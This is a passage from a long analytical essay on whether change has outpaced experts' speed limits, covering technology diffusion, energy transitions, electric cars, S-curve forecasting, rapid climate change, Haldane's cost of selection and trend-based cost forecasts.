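Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 47 years after invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies, including newer ones, and puts the average at 41 years. It also finds that the lag has shortened over time. However, developing countries use the technologies only about half as intensively as rich ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that differences in use between countries shrink by about 4% a year, and have shrunk three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

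Some of this acceleration may come from the choice of technologies. Something invented in 1990 can't yet have taken 47 years to spread, so a list of important recent inventions will contain mostly the ones that spread quickly.

Adoption also looks faster if a chart starts when a product takes off, because the chart leaves out the "formative phase" before that. Grubler and colleagues cite a study of 16 energy technologies by Nuno Bento and Charlie Wilson, which measured this phase from the first regular sales until 2.5% of potential users had adopted. It lasted 22 years on average.

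How quickly mobile phones spread depends on when you start counting. The first American cellular network opened in October 1983, and by 2000 the country had over 100 million subscribers, according to the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*. That is 17 years after the opening, but 53 years after 1947, when AT&T, then the national telephone company, first wanted to develop the technology. Much of the earlier delay was political. Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier* describes how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved radio frequencies for television stations that mostly never existed, and took ten years to respond to a request AT&T made in 1958. A 1991 study that Reason cites found that networks could have been running in 1973. So a long lag after invention doesn't always mean that people are slow to adopt a product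 once they can buy it.

The lag between invention and adoption has also shortened, so late starting dates cannot explain all of the acceleration. They do exaggerate it in popular charts that compare the telephone's spread over a century with an app's spread over a few years.

### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

In the best-known version of the story, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey in 1980 to forecast the mobile phone market, and McKinsey predicted 900,000 phones in the United States by 2000. Reason gives the actual number as more than 109 million, about 120 times as many.

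The origin of the forecast is uncertain. *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* (Los Angeles Times, August 1993) attributed it to an unnamed consultant and said it had "apparently" persuaded AT&T's executives to play down the technology. Sisodia credits Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Covell, in *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, writes that Craig McCaw, a cable television owner, found the number in 1981 in a document AT&T had filed with the FCC. McCaw thought 900,000 customers would be a good business and started buying licences. AT&T later bought his company for more than $11 billion.

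AT&T's public expectations were soon much higher. According to Time's *Why So Many Are Going Beep!*, written shortly before the first network opened, AT&T expected 1.5 million customers of its own by 1990, and the trade association Telocator thought Americans might be using up to 3 million mobile phones by then. Davis reports in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* that when companies first applied for licences in 1982, the conventional estimate of the market was 2% of the population, or about 4.6 million people. That estimate came from AT&T's trial with 2,000 customers in Chicago. So if McKinsey did forecast 900,000, few people in the industry seem to have believed it three years later.

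The forecasts for 1990 were too low, but by much less. The Southeast Missourian's *Phone home from the road* gives industry counts of 3.5 million subscribers in December 1989 and 5.3 million a year later, or 1.2 to 1.8 times Telocator's upper estimate. Davis also cites a survey of 27 new networks, which had on average 14% more subscribers after six months than their owners had forecast.

Forecasters kept underestimating the spread of mobile phones even after they knew that earlier forecasts had been wrong. In about 1991 the telephone company GTE expected about 40 million American subscribers by 2000, according to Tech Monitor, and the actual number was 2.7 times as high. At the industry's tenth birthday in 1993, analysts joked about how wrong the early forecasts had been, then predicted 25 million subscribers by 1997, according to a 1999 RCR Wireless News article reprinted in Hill (2020),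 *#TBT*. By early 1999 there were more than 60 million. Price probably explains much of the error. In 1983 a car phone cost $1,500–2,500, a portable one cost $3,500–4,500, and the monthly bill was expected to exceed $150, so a forecaster who pictured that product could reasonably expect only business customers.

The 900,000 forecast is a poor example of change happening faster than experts thought possible. Its source is disputed, other people in the industry expected far more, and it was a best guess rather than a claim about what was possible. The size of the error also depends on how it is measured. The country had about 8,000 subscribers at the end of 1983, so reaching 900,000 in 2000 would have required growth of 32% a year. Actual growth was 75% a year, about 2.3 times that rate, which made the final number of subscribers 120 times the forecast.

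### How long do energy transitions take?

Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy, makes the best-known case that adoption is slow. He calls energy transitions "inherently prolonged affairs" (quoted in a talk by Sovacool, 2021), particularly in large countries that use a lot of energy per person. Power stations, refineries and pipelines are expensive and depend on each other, so a country cannot quickly replace them all.

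Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, responded in 2016 by listing ten transitions that each took 16 years or less. They included gas stoves in Indonesia, nuclear power in France, air conditioning in the United States and the end of coal power in Ontario.

Grubler and colleagues replied that he was comparing unlike things. His count of Brazilian cars used sales, and several of his cases came from small markets, or from countries that adopted a technology after others had spent decades improving it. He also measured how long a technology took to reach 25% of its market, whereas the historical studies usually measured to 50%. Grubler and colleagues say that this halves the transition times. Their correction is too large for changes that follow a logistic curve and start at 1%, as they say his examples do, because such a curve takes only about 1.3 times as long to reach 50% as to reach 25%.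 (Starting at 10%, it would take twice as long.) Even after they double his figures, the cases they consider comparable took 6 to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 years for the decline of coal in western Europe.

Their strongest evidence concerns complexity. They compare changes in transport in the United States and the Soviet Union, measuring the years each took to go from 10% to 90% of its final extent:

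| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives | 12 | 13 |
| Improving existing railway track | 26 | 27 |
| Building the railway network | 54 | 37, then 44 in a second wave |
| Building all transport infrastructure | 80 | 80 |

Replacing one machine with another took about a decade under both capitalism and central planning, but building a whole system took several decades. That suggests politics affects the speed of change less than the number of things that have to change together does, though two countries and four kinds of change are a small sample.

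The speed of adoption also depends on cost and benefit. Grubler and colleagues cite older studies of industrial innovations by Edwin Mansfield and Stephen Davies, in which adoption took from 2 years for tin cans in American breweries to 52 years for a textile technology in Britain. The size of the investment, the expected profit and the industry explained most of the difference. Indonesians switched to gas stoves quickly because the government gave the stoves away and subsidised the gas. India ran many programmes to change the fuel its households used, but had no comparable success. Sovacool's list leaves out failures like this, which makes change look faster.

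But nuclear power, jet aircraft and a new method of refining oil all had formative phases shorter than the usual 22 years around the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price. *The history and politics of energy transitions* concludes that both sides are partly right.

Smil's claim comes close to a speed limit, but it is hard to refute because "prolonged" has no number attached. Grubler and colleagues write only that a worldwide shift to sustainable energy is "highly likely" to take many decades. They do cite a numerical pattern proposed by Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, in which a new energy technology grows by about 26% a year for two decades, until it supplies around 1% of the world's energy, and then slows down. Solar power grew by 42.5% a year for three decades, about 1.6 times that rate, although it started from almost nothing.

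### Electric cars in Norway and China

Grubler and colleagues ended their discussion of Indonesia by asking readers to compare its free stoves with electric cars in California, where Teslas were expensive and chargers scarce. They gave no forecast but clearly doubted that electric cars would spread as easily.

Electric cars spread faster in Norway than experts expected. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) reports that they rose from 22% of Norwegian car sales in 2015 to 80% in 2021. At that pace, a technology following a logistic curve would go from 10% to 90% of sales in about ten years, slightly less time than the United States took to replace its steam locomotives. But Norway is a small, rich country whose government gave electric cars large tax advantages, so it fits the pattern that Grubler and colleagues described.

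China is a better test because it is the world's largest car market. In November 2020 its government set a target for electric cars and plug-in hybrids to make up about 20% of new vehicle sales by 2025. According to the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers, their share rose from about 5% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, so China passed the target three years early. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since officials may choose one they expect to beat.

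Worldwide, electric cars made up about 20% of sales but only 5% of all cars in 2024. Wagenvoort writes that forecasters have consistently underestimated them, but one of his examples is doubtful. He says that the IEA forecast a 23% share of sales for 2024 and that the market reached it a year early, yet his own table puts the 2024 share at only about 20%. Some recent forecasts for 2030 range from 62% to 80% of sales, while others are below 65%, so experts don't agree on an upper limit that the market could exceed. Fast growth in sales is also compatible with Smil's view, because petrol cars remain on the road for many years after people stop buying them.

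### Why an early S-curve gives a poor forecast

Analysts often forecast adoption by fitting an S-curve to the first years of data, but those years contain very little information about where the curve will end. On a logistic curve, the yearly growth rate is roughly *k*(1 − *A*/*L*), where *k* is the early growth rate, *A* is the number of people who own the product, and *L* is the ceiling. If *k* is 30% and 5 million people own the product, the growth rate is 28.5% with a ceiling of 100 million and 26.3% with a ceiling of 40 million, a difference small enough that one unusual year can hide it.

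Wagenvoort measured the problem by simulating adoption curves whose ceilings he knew. He added random noise to each, fitted an S-curve to the early part and repeated this 10,000 times. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of its true value, and half of the estimates were between 20% and 55%. The fitted curves also placed the point of fastest growth about three years too early, so the typical forecast began to fall below the true curve when adoption reached about 20%. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. Estimates of the early growth rate were about right.

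Another common fitting method gave a median estimate of 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it. The mean estimate was therefore far too high, even though the median was too low. This may help explain why Jakhmola and colleagues find that early fits for wind and solar tend to overestimate the ceiling, while Wagenvoort finds that early fits underestimate it. Another possible reason is that Wagenvoort's simulated markets don't include the new policies and rival products that appear in real ones.

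Wagenvoort connects the bias to Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In his account, careful statisticians could make this mistake without being pessimists.

He also proposes a correction that simulates many curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far fits to those curves miss the true ceiling, and adjusts the real estimate by that factor. This works well on simulated data with little noise. On real data, it projects that electric cars will make up about 70% of world sales in 2030, which would require the whole world to change at about five sixths of Norway's pace. But this projection relies on only 15 years of sales data, which are about four times as noisy as the data in his main simulation. For solar power, the method implies nearly 1,200 gigawatts of new capacity a year until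 2030, about twice what the IEA now expects, which suggests that correcting a low forecast can easily make it too high.

### AI adoption in late 2026

More than a billion people use AI, about one in eight people worldwide. It took four years to reach that number after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, though researchers had worked on language models long before then. Chatbots run on phones and computers that people already own, and Grubler and colleagues found that technologies spread fastest when they fit into an existing system.

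Regular use is much less common. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

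These numbers describe different groups, so they don't form a single sequence. McKinsey's share of companies that report an effect on profit is higher than the Census Bureau's share of businesses that use AI at all, which is possible only because the two surveyed different sets of companies. The numbers also can't show whether AI has spread faster or more slowly than experts thought possible unless someone compares them with dated forecasts of the same measures.

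Early adoption figures also don't show where adoption will level off. Wagenvoort lists AI among the technologies for which early S-curve fits are likely to mislead. People who argue that slow adoption will limit AI's effects can point to the unchanged 37%, but a company that starts using AI this year may see no effect on its profits until it changes how its employees work.

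## Have natural scientists set speed limits on nature that proved wrong?

Experts might misjudge how fast prices, products and inflation can change because these depend on people's decisions, but natural scientists have also claimed that nature can change only so fast. For much of the twentieth century, nearly all climate scientists believed that the climate took thousands of years to shift. Ice from Greenland then showed that a large shift had happened within about a decade. In 1957 a British geneticist calculated that natural selection replaces only about one gene every 300 generations, a figure biologists still argue about.

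### How the minimum time for climate change shrank

*The Discovery of Rapid Climate Change* (Physics Today, 2003), by the historian Spencer Weart, traces the first belief, and his *Rapid Climate Change* (American Institute of Physics) does so at greater length. In 1925 the climatologist C. E. P. Brooks suggested that melting snow could expose dark ground, which would absorb more sunlight and melt more snow. He thought temperatures might rise by tens of degrees "in the course of a single season", which most of his colleagues found preposterous.

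Natural scientists had reasons to expect slow change. An ice sheet a kilometre thick needs thousands of years to build up or melt. Geologists also believed that the same forces had always shaped the Earth, and some took this to mean that nothing in the past had changed faster than what people could observe today. Geologists had spent a century arguing with people who explained rocks by Noah's Flood, so talk of sudden catastrophe reminded them of religious dogma.

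Weart reports that scientists in the 1950s thought large temperature swings took tens of thousands of years. In the 1970s they thought thousands, and in the 1980s hundreds. A few researchers were always ahead of this consensus. In 1956 Hans Suess found in seabed mud that the last ice age had ended with warming of about 1°C per thousand years, which was as fast as anyone expected. In 1960 Wallace Broecker and two colleagues argued for a shift of 5–10°C in less than a thousand years, which most other scientists found barely plausible. In 1971 a Danish and American team studying ice from Camp Century in Greenland reported shifts that seemed to have taken only a century or two. But in 1975 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences still expected only relatively small changes, over centuries or longer, though it admitted it might have overlooked some mechanisms.

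### What the Greenland ice showed

Snow on Greenland turns into yearly layers of ice, and the mix of light and heavy oxygen atoms in each layer depends on the temperature when the snow fell. In the early 1990s a European and an American team each drilled about three kilometres down through the highest part of the ice sheet. They drilled 30 kilometres apart so that any change found in both cores had to come from the climate and not from a local fold in the ice.

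The two cores matched almost all the way down. Greenland had sometimes warmed by 7°C in less than 50 years. The most striking change came at the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold spell about 12,000 years ago. The ice changed visibly within three yearly layers in the American core and within at most five in the European one. Weart says most of the warming, about 9°C, happened within a decade. Alley, Meese and colleagues (1993), in *Abrupt increase in Greenland snow accumulation*, found that yearly snowfall doubled, possibly in one to three years. Earlier evidence from Greenland had suggested that the change in oxygen took about 50 years and the change in dust took 20 or less.

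Seabed mud and cave deposits later confirmed that these swings affected much of the Northern Hemisphere. But by about 2010, scientists had established that the Southern Hemisphere kept warming during the Younger Dryas, so the abrupt change was not global. The old argument that ice sheets take thousands of years to melt was correct, but scientists wrongly applied it to the air and the surface of the sea, which can warm or cool long before the ice has melted.

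### Why older records could not have shown a fast change

On most of the deep seabed, mud builds up by only a few centimetres per thousand years, and burrowing worms stir it. If it builds up by 3 cm per thousand years and the worms mix the top 6 cm, each sample blends about 2,000 years of climate. If the sea then warmed by 8°C, a sediment core would show a gentle rise of roughly 4°C per thousand years, whether the warming took ten years or five centuries.

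Other methods also made rapid changes hard to detect. Pollen specialists routinely cut their cores into 10-cm slices, so they could not see a change that happened within one centimetre. A forest might also take a century to reflect even an overnight change in climate. Early radiocarbon dates were accurate only to within about a thousand years, so nobody could check whether sudden changes in different countries had happened at the same time.

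Records like these can only set an upper limit on how long a change took. Some researchers acknowledged this. Russell Coope, who studied fossil beetles in English peat, reported a swing of about 3°C within a thousand years "at most", because his data could not have revealed a faster change. Most experts instead assumed that the climate could not change faster than their methods could measure.

Some records did have enough detail. The mud of many northern lakes has a separate layer for each year, and some of it contained abrupt jumps. Scientists attributed these to forest fires, streams that had changed course or farmers clearing land. They had good reason to be cautious. A rapid warming that researchers reported in 1956 turned out to result from how they had analysed their samples. As late as 1993, the European team reported a 14-degree cold snap during the previous warm period, more than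 100,000 years ago. Comparison with the American core, which allowed scientists to tell real jumps from false ones, showed that flowing ice had mixed the layers near the bottom.

Computer models didn't correct the mistake. Broecker complained in 1987 that when a climate model produced odd jumps, its builders reworked it until the results were smooth. The results then reflected the modellers' own expectations, as did those of energy models that capped deployment.

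In the climate case, most experts agreed, with only a few dissenters such as Brooks and Broecker. The evidence from dated statements is weaker. The 1975 report is one, but it was closer to a best guess than to a stated maximum, and much of the evidence for what scientists believed comes from Weart, who wrote after they had changed their minds. Climate changed much faster than experts expected, but we can estimate the difference only roughly. In the 1950s, a "rapid" change meant one that took about a thousand years. The shorter times of 50 years and a decade, which are 20 and 100 times faster, come from Greenland, while the experts were often talking about the whole world.

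A record of slow change is therefore evidence of a speed limit only if the method could have detected faster change. But proof that fast change is possible doesn't make it likely soon. Broecker warned for years that global warming might shut down the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, then conceded that he had overestimated the danger. More recent studies have revived the concern, and in 2021 the IPCC had only "medium confidence" that the currents would not collapse before 2100.

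### Haldane's cost of selection

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published his limit on the speed of evolution in 1957, in a paper reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). His first example was the peppered moth. After soot blackened the tree trunks in industrial England, birds easily spotted the pale moths and could halve their share of the population in a single day. The species survived, but if ten independent traits had come under equally strong selection at once, only one moth in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would have been left.

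Haldane then worked out how many deaths it takes to replace one gene. Suppose a better variant of a gene appears, and for every carrier of the new variant that survives, only 1 − *k* carriers of the old one do. If *q* is the share of the population with the old variant, selection kills a fraction *kq* of the population in each generation. When selection is weak, *q* falls by *kq*(1 − *q*) per generation. The deaths in a generation therefore equal the fall in *q* divided by 1 − *q*, and *k* cancels out. Added up over the whole replacement, the cost is

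*D* ≈ −ln *p*₀

where *p*₀ is the share that had the new variant at the start. If that was one in 10,000, *D* is 9.2, so the deaths add up to 9.2 times the population. Stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but needs fewer generations, and the total stays about the same. The cost is usually higher in animals and plants with two copies of each gene, because an old copy can partly or wholly hide the effect of a new one. Haldane estimated a range of 10 to 100 and took 30 as a representative value.

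If a species replaces one gene every *n* generations, selection must kill on average 30/*n* of the population in each generation. Haldane thought that about 10% was realistic, which gives one gene every 300 generations. As with a fixed sacrifice ratio for inflation, the speed of evolution depends on how much loss the population can bear at a time.

Haldane allowed that a species could replace genes faster than one every 300 generations, and he expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision". By his formula, a species whose capacity to reproduce had fallen by half could replace a gene every 43 generations, though he doubted that this was common. A rate of one every 7.5 generations would "hardly be compatible with survival". He also allowed for exceptions such as the first land vertebrates, which had few competitors and could perhaps have survived a tenfold reduction in reproductive capacity,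 enough to replace a gene every 13 generations.

### Kimura's use of the limit

By the 1960s biologists could count the differences between versions of the same protein in different mammals. Motoo Kimura's *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968) estimated from a few proteins that a chain of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, changes once in 28 million years. A mammal's genome is long enough to encode about 13 million such chains. If all of it changes at this pace, a species replaces one DNA letter roughly every two years.

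Kimura's figures imply a four-year generation for mammals, so Haldane's 300 generations would take about 1,200 years. The measured rate was therefore about 600 times Haldane's limit. If selection had caused all these changes, Haldane's formula would require the best-adapted individual to leave about 10²⁶ surviving offspring for every one that an average individual left.

Kimura concluded that Haldane's limit was right and that selection had not caused most of the changes. He argued that most mutations that spread must be nearly neutral, meaning they make almost no difference to survival, and that they spread by luck. The limit doesn't apply to neutral variants, because no individual has to die for lacking them. Neutral change can also be fast. In a population with *N* copies of a gene, *Nu* new neutral mutations appear per generation, where *u* is the mutation rate per copy, and each has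 a 1/*N* chance of eventually taking over. The population therefore replaces the gene at rate *u*, regardless of population size. Kimura's explanation became the neutral theory of molecular evolution.

### Which of Haldane's assumptions failed?

Haldane's formula compares the average individual with an ideal one that has the better variant of every gene that is spreading. *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* (2016) points out that Kimura's argument also assumes this ideal individual exists. If 100 independent variants are spreading and half the population has each one, the chance that a given individual has all of them is about one in 10³⁰. Warren Ewens therefore compared the average individual with the best one likely to be alive. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) explains that this shortens the interval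 from 300 generations to about 20 when each variant gives a 1% advantage.

Critics also attacked the way Haldane counted deaths. The mathematician William Feller objected that his total makes sense only if the population stays about the same size. Otherwise, according to *Feller's Contributions to Mathematical Biology* (2015), it can exceed the number of individuals with the old variant that were ever born. John Maynard Smith argued that one death can count towards many replacements if selection removes the individuals with the fewest good variants. But his model let the survivors refill the population every time, however many had died. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* argues that the limit holds only when badly adapted individuals die whether or not they have competitors. If overcrowding would kill most of the young anyway, selection can change which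 of them die without adding to the total.

Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein rederived the limit without Haldane's most criticised assumption, the ideal individual. They reasoned that a species can't lose more young to selection than it produces beyond those needed to replace itself. If each adult has *k* young left after accidental deaths, the shortest interval between gene replacements is −ln *p*₀ / ln *k*, where *p*₀ is the favoured gene's starting share. With *k* = 1.1, which matches Haldane's 10%, and a starting share of one in 10,000, the interval is 97 generations. Haldane's own method gives 92 for the same simple case, so removing the assumption hardly changes the result. But with *k* = 2, the interval drops to 13 generations.

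The 10% figure therefore matters most, and for decades hardly anyone questioned it. Matheson and colleagues checked it against an experiment with 517 genetic types of thale cress, a small weed, in eight different environments. In every environment, selection could account for far more than 10% of the deaths. The experiment shows that 10% is not a general maximum, although it did not reproduce natural conditions. Matheson and colleagues conclude that the speed of adaptation does have limits, but that no single formula gives them, because they depend on whether selection acts before or after overcrowding.

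Some biologists still defend the old figure. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane's Dilemma*, calculates that humans and chimpanzees have had at most 500,000 generations since their last common ancestor, enough for about 3,300 replacements by selection in the two lineages together. Their genomes differ at about 30 million places, so he concludes that selection can explain very few of the differences. If the interval between replacements were shorter, selection could explain several times as many, but still only a small share.

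The arrangement of genes on chromosomes can also limit how fast a population adapts. When two good variants arise in different individuals, they compete until sexual reproduction reshuffles the genes and brings them together. Weissman and Barton calculate in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (2012) that this competition keeps adaptation below about one replacement per 200 generations for each centimorgan, a unit of distance along a chromosome. A genome 2,000 centimorgans long could then replace up to about ten genes per generation, 3,000 times Haldane's rate.

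Haldane's claim clearly counts as a dated statement, since he published the whole calculation. It is harder to say how far evolution exceeded his limit. Kimura's factor of 600 measures the excess only if selection caused all the changes he counted, which he denied. Matheson and colleagues cite recent evidence that selection caused a large share of protein changes, which weakens Kimura's original argument, but some of these estimates include neutral variants that spread because they were next to useful ones. Haldane's mathematics follows from his assumptions, so this case differs from that of the climate, where poor measurements hid the fast changes. He got the number 300 by dividing the deaths needed to replace one gene, which he calculated as 30 times the population, by the share of a population that selection can kill in each generation, which he guessed was 10%. Haldane called 300 only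 "a more probable figure", but later writers treated the 10% as a cap.

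## Would simply extending the trend have beaten the experts?

Most experts in the earlier cases reasoned about causes, such as wage contracts, factory capacity and drug trials. A forecaster can also ignore the causes and assume that a cost will keep falling at its past rate. This would have worked much better for solar power in the 2010s than the energy models did. But solar became famous because its trend lasted, so it can't show how well the method works in general. Researchers have tested the method on dozens of other technologies and compared its forecasts with those of expert panels.

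### Extending the trend over time

A Moore's-law forecast is more useful if it comes with an estimate of how wrong it could be. Farmer and Lafond derived one in *How predictable is technological progress?* by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of cost, *μ* is the drift (the average yearly change, negative when cost is falling) and *n* is a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, *K*, is the volatility. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if a silicon shortage makes panels 10% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year goes up by 10%. By contrast, someone who draws a straight line through all the past data expects the price to return to the line.

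The forecast for *τ* years ahead is today's *y* plus *τ* times the estimated drift. The variance of its error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second arises because the estimated drift is slightly wrong, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year. For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket is 30 if the record has five yearly changes and 13 if it has 33. With a volatility of 0.15, a typical error (one standard deviation) is then a factor of 2.3 with the short record and 1.7 with the long one.

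Farmer and Lafond applied this to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Over the 17 years to 2030 the drift adds up to −1.7, and e⁻¹·⁷ is about 0.18, so the median forecast is 15 cents. The bracket is 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √25.8 = 0.76. For panels to cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, the errors would have to add up to +1.7, or 2.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of a little over 1%. Farmer and Lafond put it at about 5%, because tests on past data had convinced them that the simple formula gave too narrow a range.

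### How the method did on past data

In a backtest, researchers make a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then compare it with what happened. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, polyester and beer. They estimated each technology's drift from only five yearly changes, which let them make as many forecasts as possible. They looked up to 20 years ahead from every possible date and made 6,391 forecasts in total.

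The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond therefore assumed that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. With the carry-over parameter set to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at almost every horizon. For solar panels, this correction raises the standard deviation for 2030 from 0.76 to 1.03, which gives the 5% probability and a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.18 per watt.

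Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so the average error size was expected to come out right. The average carry-over in the cost data was only about 0.25, a value their statistical tests rejected. The backtest is better evidence for how errors grow with the horizon, since one parameter could not have produced that pattern by itself. Forecasts also improved by about as much as the formula implies when they used up to 16 yearly changes instead of five, so the older data were still useful.

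Forecasts that extended the trend more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic about how fast the costs of these technologies would fall. The energy models, by contrast, were too pessimistic about solar.

The choice of technologies also made the method look better. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose costs had risen by about 14% a year. About three quarters of the technologies they kept were chemicals or basic metals. Much of the chemical data came from a book published in 1972, so those series end before the oil crisis of 1973 made raw materials for plastics far more expensive.

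### Extending the trend with production

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated that the exponent *b* in Wright's law is 0.38 for solar panels. One doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2⁻⁰·³⁸, or 0.77, so a panel that costs $1.00 will cost 77 cents after one doubling and 59 cents after two. As in the random walk, they forecast from yearly changes, with *x* as cumulative production:

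*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ − *b*(ln *x*ₜ − ln *x*ₜ₋₁) + *n*ₜ

They repeated the backtest with 51 technologies, nearly all of them from the first test. This time they estimated the carry-over from the cost series, where it averaged 0.19, instead of adjusting it to fit the forecast errors. That makes this test more convincing than the first, and the real errors were still consistent with the model. Way and colleagues, who rely on both backtests for their own forecasts, say predicted and actual accuracy match closely at every horizon up to 20 years.

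However, Lafond and colleagues assumed that the forecaster knew future production exactly, and even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's. In practice, a forecaster also has to predict production, and the history of solar installations shows how hard that is.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) had obtained a similar result in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, which compared six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that used only the current year's production did worse over short horizons but not much worse over longer ones, which suggests that large factories reduce costs, as experience does. A formula combining Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Forecast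 accuracy depended much more on the technology than on the formula.

Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues also forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two. Way and colleagues use a world average of 5.7 cents for solar electricity that year. That average includes large solar farms, which produce cheaper electricity than home systems, so the forecast was probably a little too optimistic.

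These three backtests are not independent. Farmer worked on all of them, and they draw mostly on the same database, compiled from published studies of falling costs. Lafond and colleagues warn that this probably makes the sample strongly biased, because technologies that never got cheaper are less likely to appear in it.

### Why nobody can say which law is right

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws agree as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. In the solar data that Lafond and colleagues used, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. Multiplying this by 0.38 gives a yearly fall of 0.121 in the logarithm of price, which matches the measured fall. The formulas for the two laws' forecast errors also become identical when production grows exponentially.

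Production of most technologies in the database grew roughly exponentially. Cumulative production grew even more smoothly, because one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. When yearly production grows by about 10% a year, growth in cumulative production has only about a twentieth of the variance of growth in yearly production. The data therefore contain few cases where production stalled, which researchers would need in order to check whether costs then stopped falling.

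The estimated exponent can mean little when a product's cumulative production grows slowly. The cost of neoprene rubber fell by about 2% a year while its cumulative production grew by 1.5%. The resulting exponent implies that neoprene gets 63% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, but a doubling would take 46 years and the record covers only 13.

Which law is right matters for policy, because subsidising solar panels today makes later ones cheaper if production lowers costs, but not if costs fall with time alone. Falling costs could also cause production to rise, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues mention a 2008 study in which the experience curve was far more accurate than a time trend. They also mention a 2016 study in which costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.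 Baumgärtner and Farmer still describe the two laws as the best statistical methods for forecasting average costs.

### Asking a panel of experts

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a best estimate of a future cost and a range around it. The range often runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so it should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares such estimates, and forecasts from four versions of Wright's and Moore's laws, with actual costs in 2019. This comparison was possible for six technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which use electricity to make hydrogen (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

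The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts higher than the actual cost for five of the six. Meng and colleagues suggest that new climate policies and market changes had sped up progress across the whole energy sector, which neither old data nor expert opinion had captured.

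Six technologies are a small sample, and the same policies affected several of them, so the forecast errors are not independent. No forecast looked more than ten years ahead. The researchers did not take the result as evidence that models are better in most cases, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

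Experts also underestimated how fast wind power and batteries would get cheaper. Wind costs fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than a panel of experts had predicted in 2015. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that a new panel in 2020 expected future costs to be half of what the first panel had predicted. For electric trucks, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that put the price of a battery pack at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The average price of battery packs was already $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025.

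Experts are sometimes too optimistic, though. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, find that forecasters in the 2010s expected nuclear power to cost less than it did and offshore wind to cost more. Extending the trend for nuclear power would have helped by making forecasters less optimistic.

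### Why experts did not extend the trend

One possible reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compounding. In Schonger and Sele's epidemic experiment, participants who heard that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median guess that corresponds to less than 10% a day. Someone who makes this mistake will expect far too few solar panels. But the bias doesn't directly explain why experts expected panels to cost more than they did, because a person who adds up yearly percentages instead of compounding them will overestimate how far a price falls. It could make a cost forecast too high only indirectly, if the forecaster underestimates production and therefore expects manufacturers to learn less.

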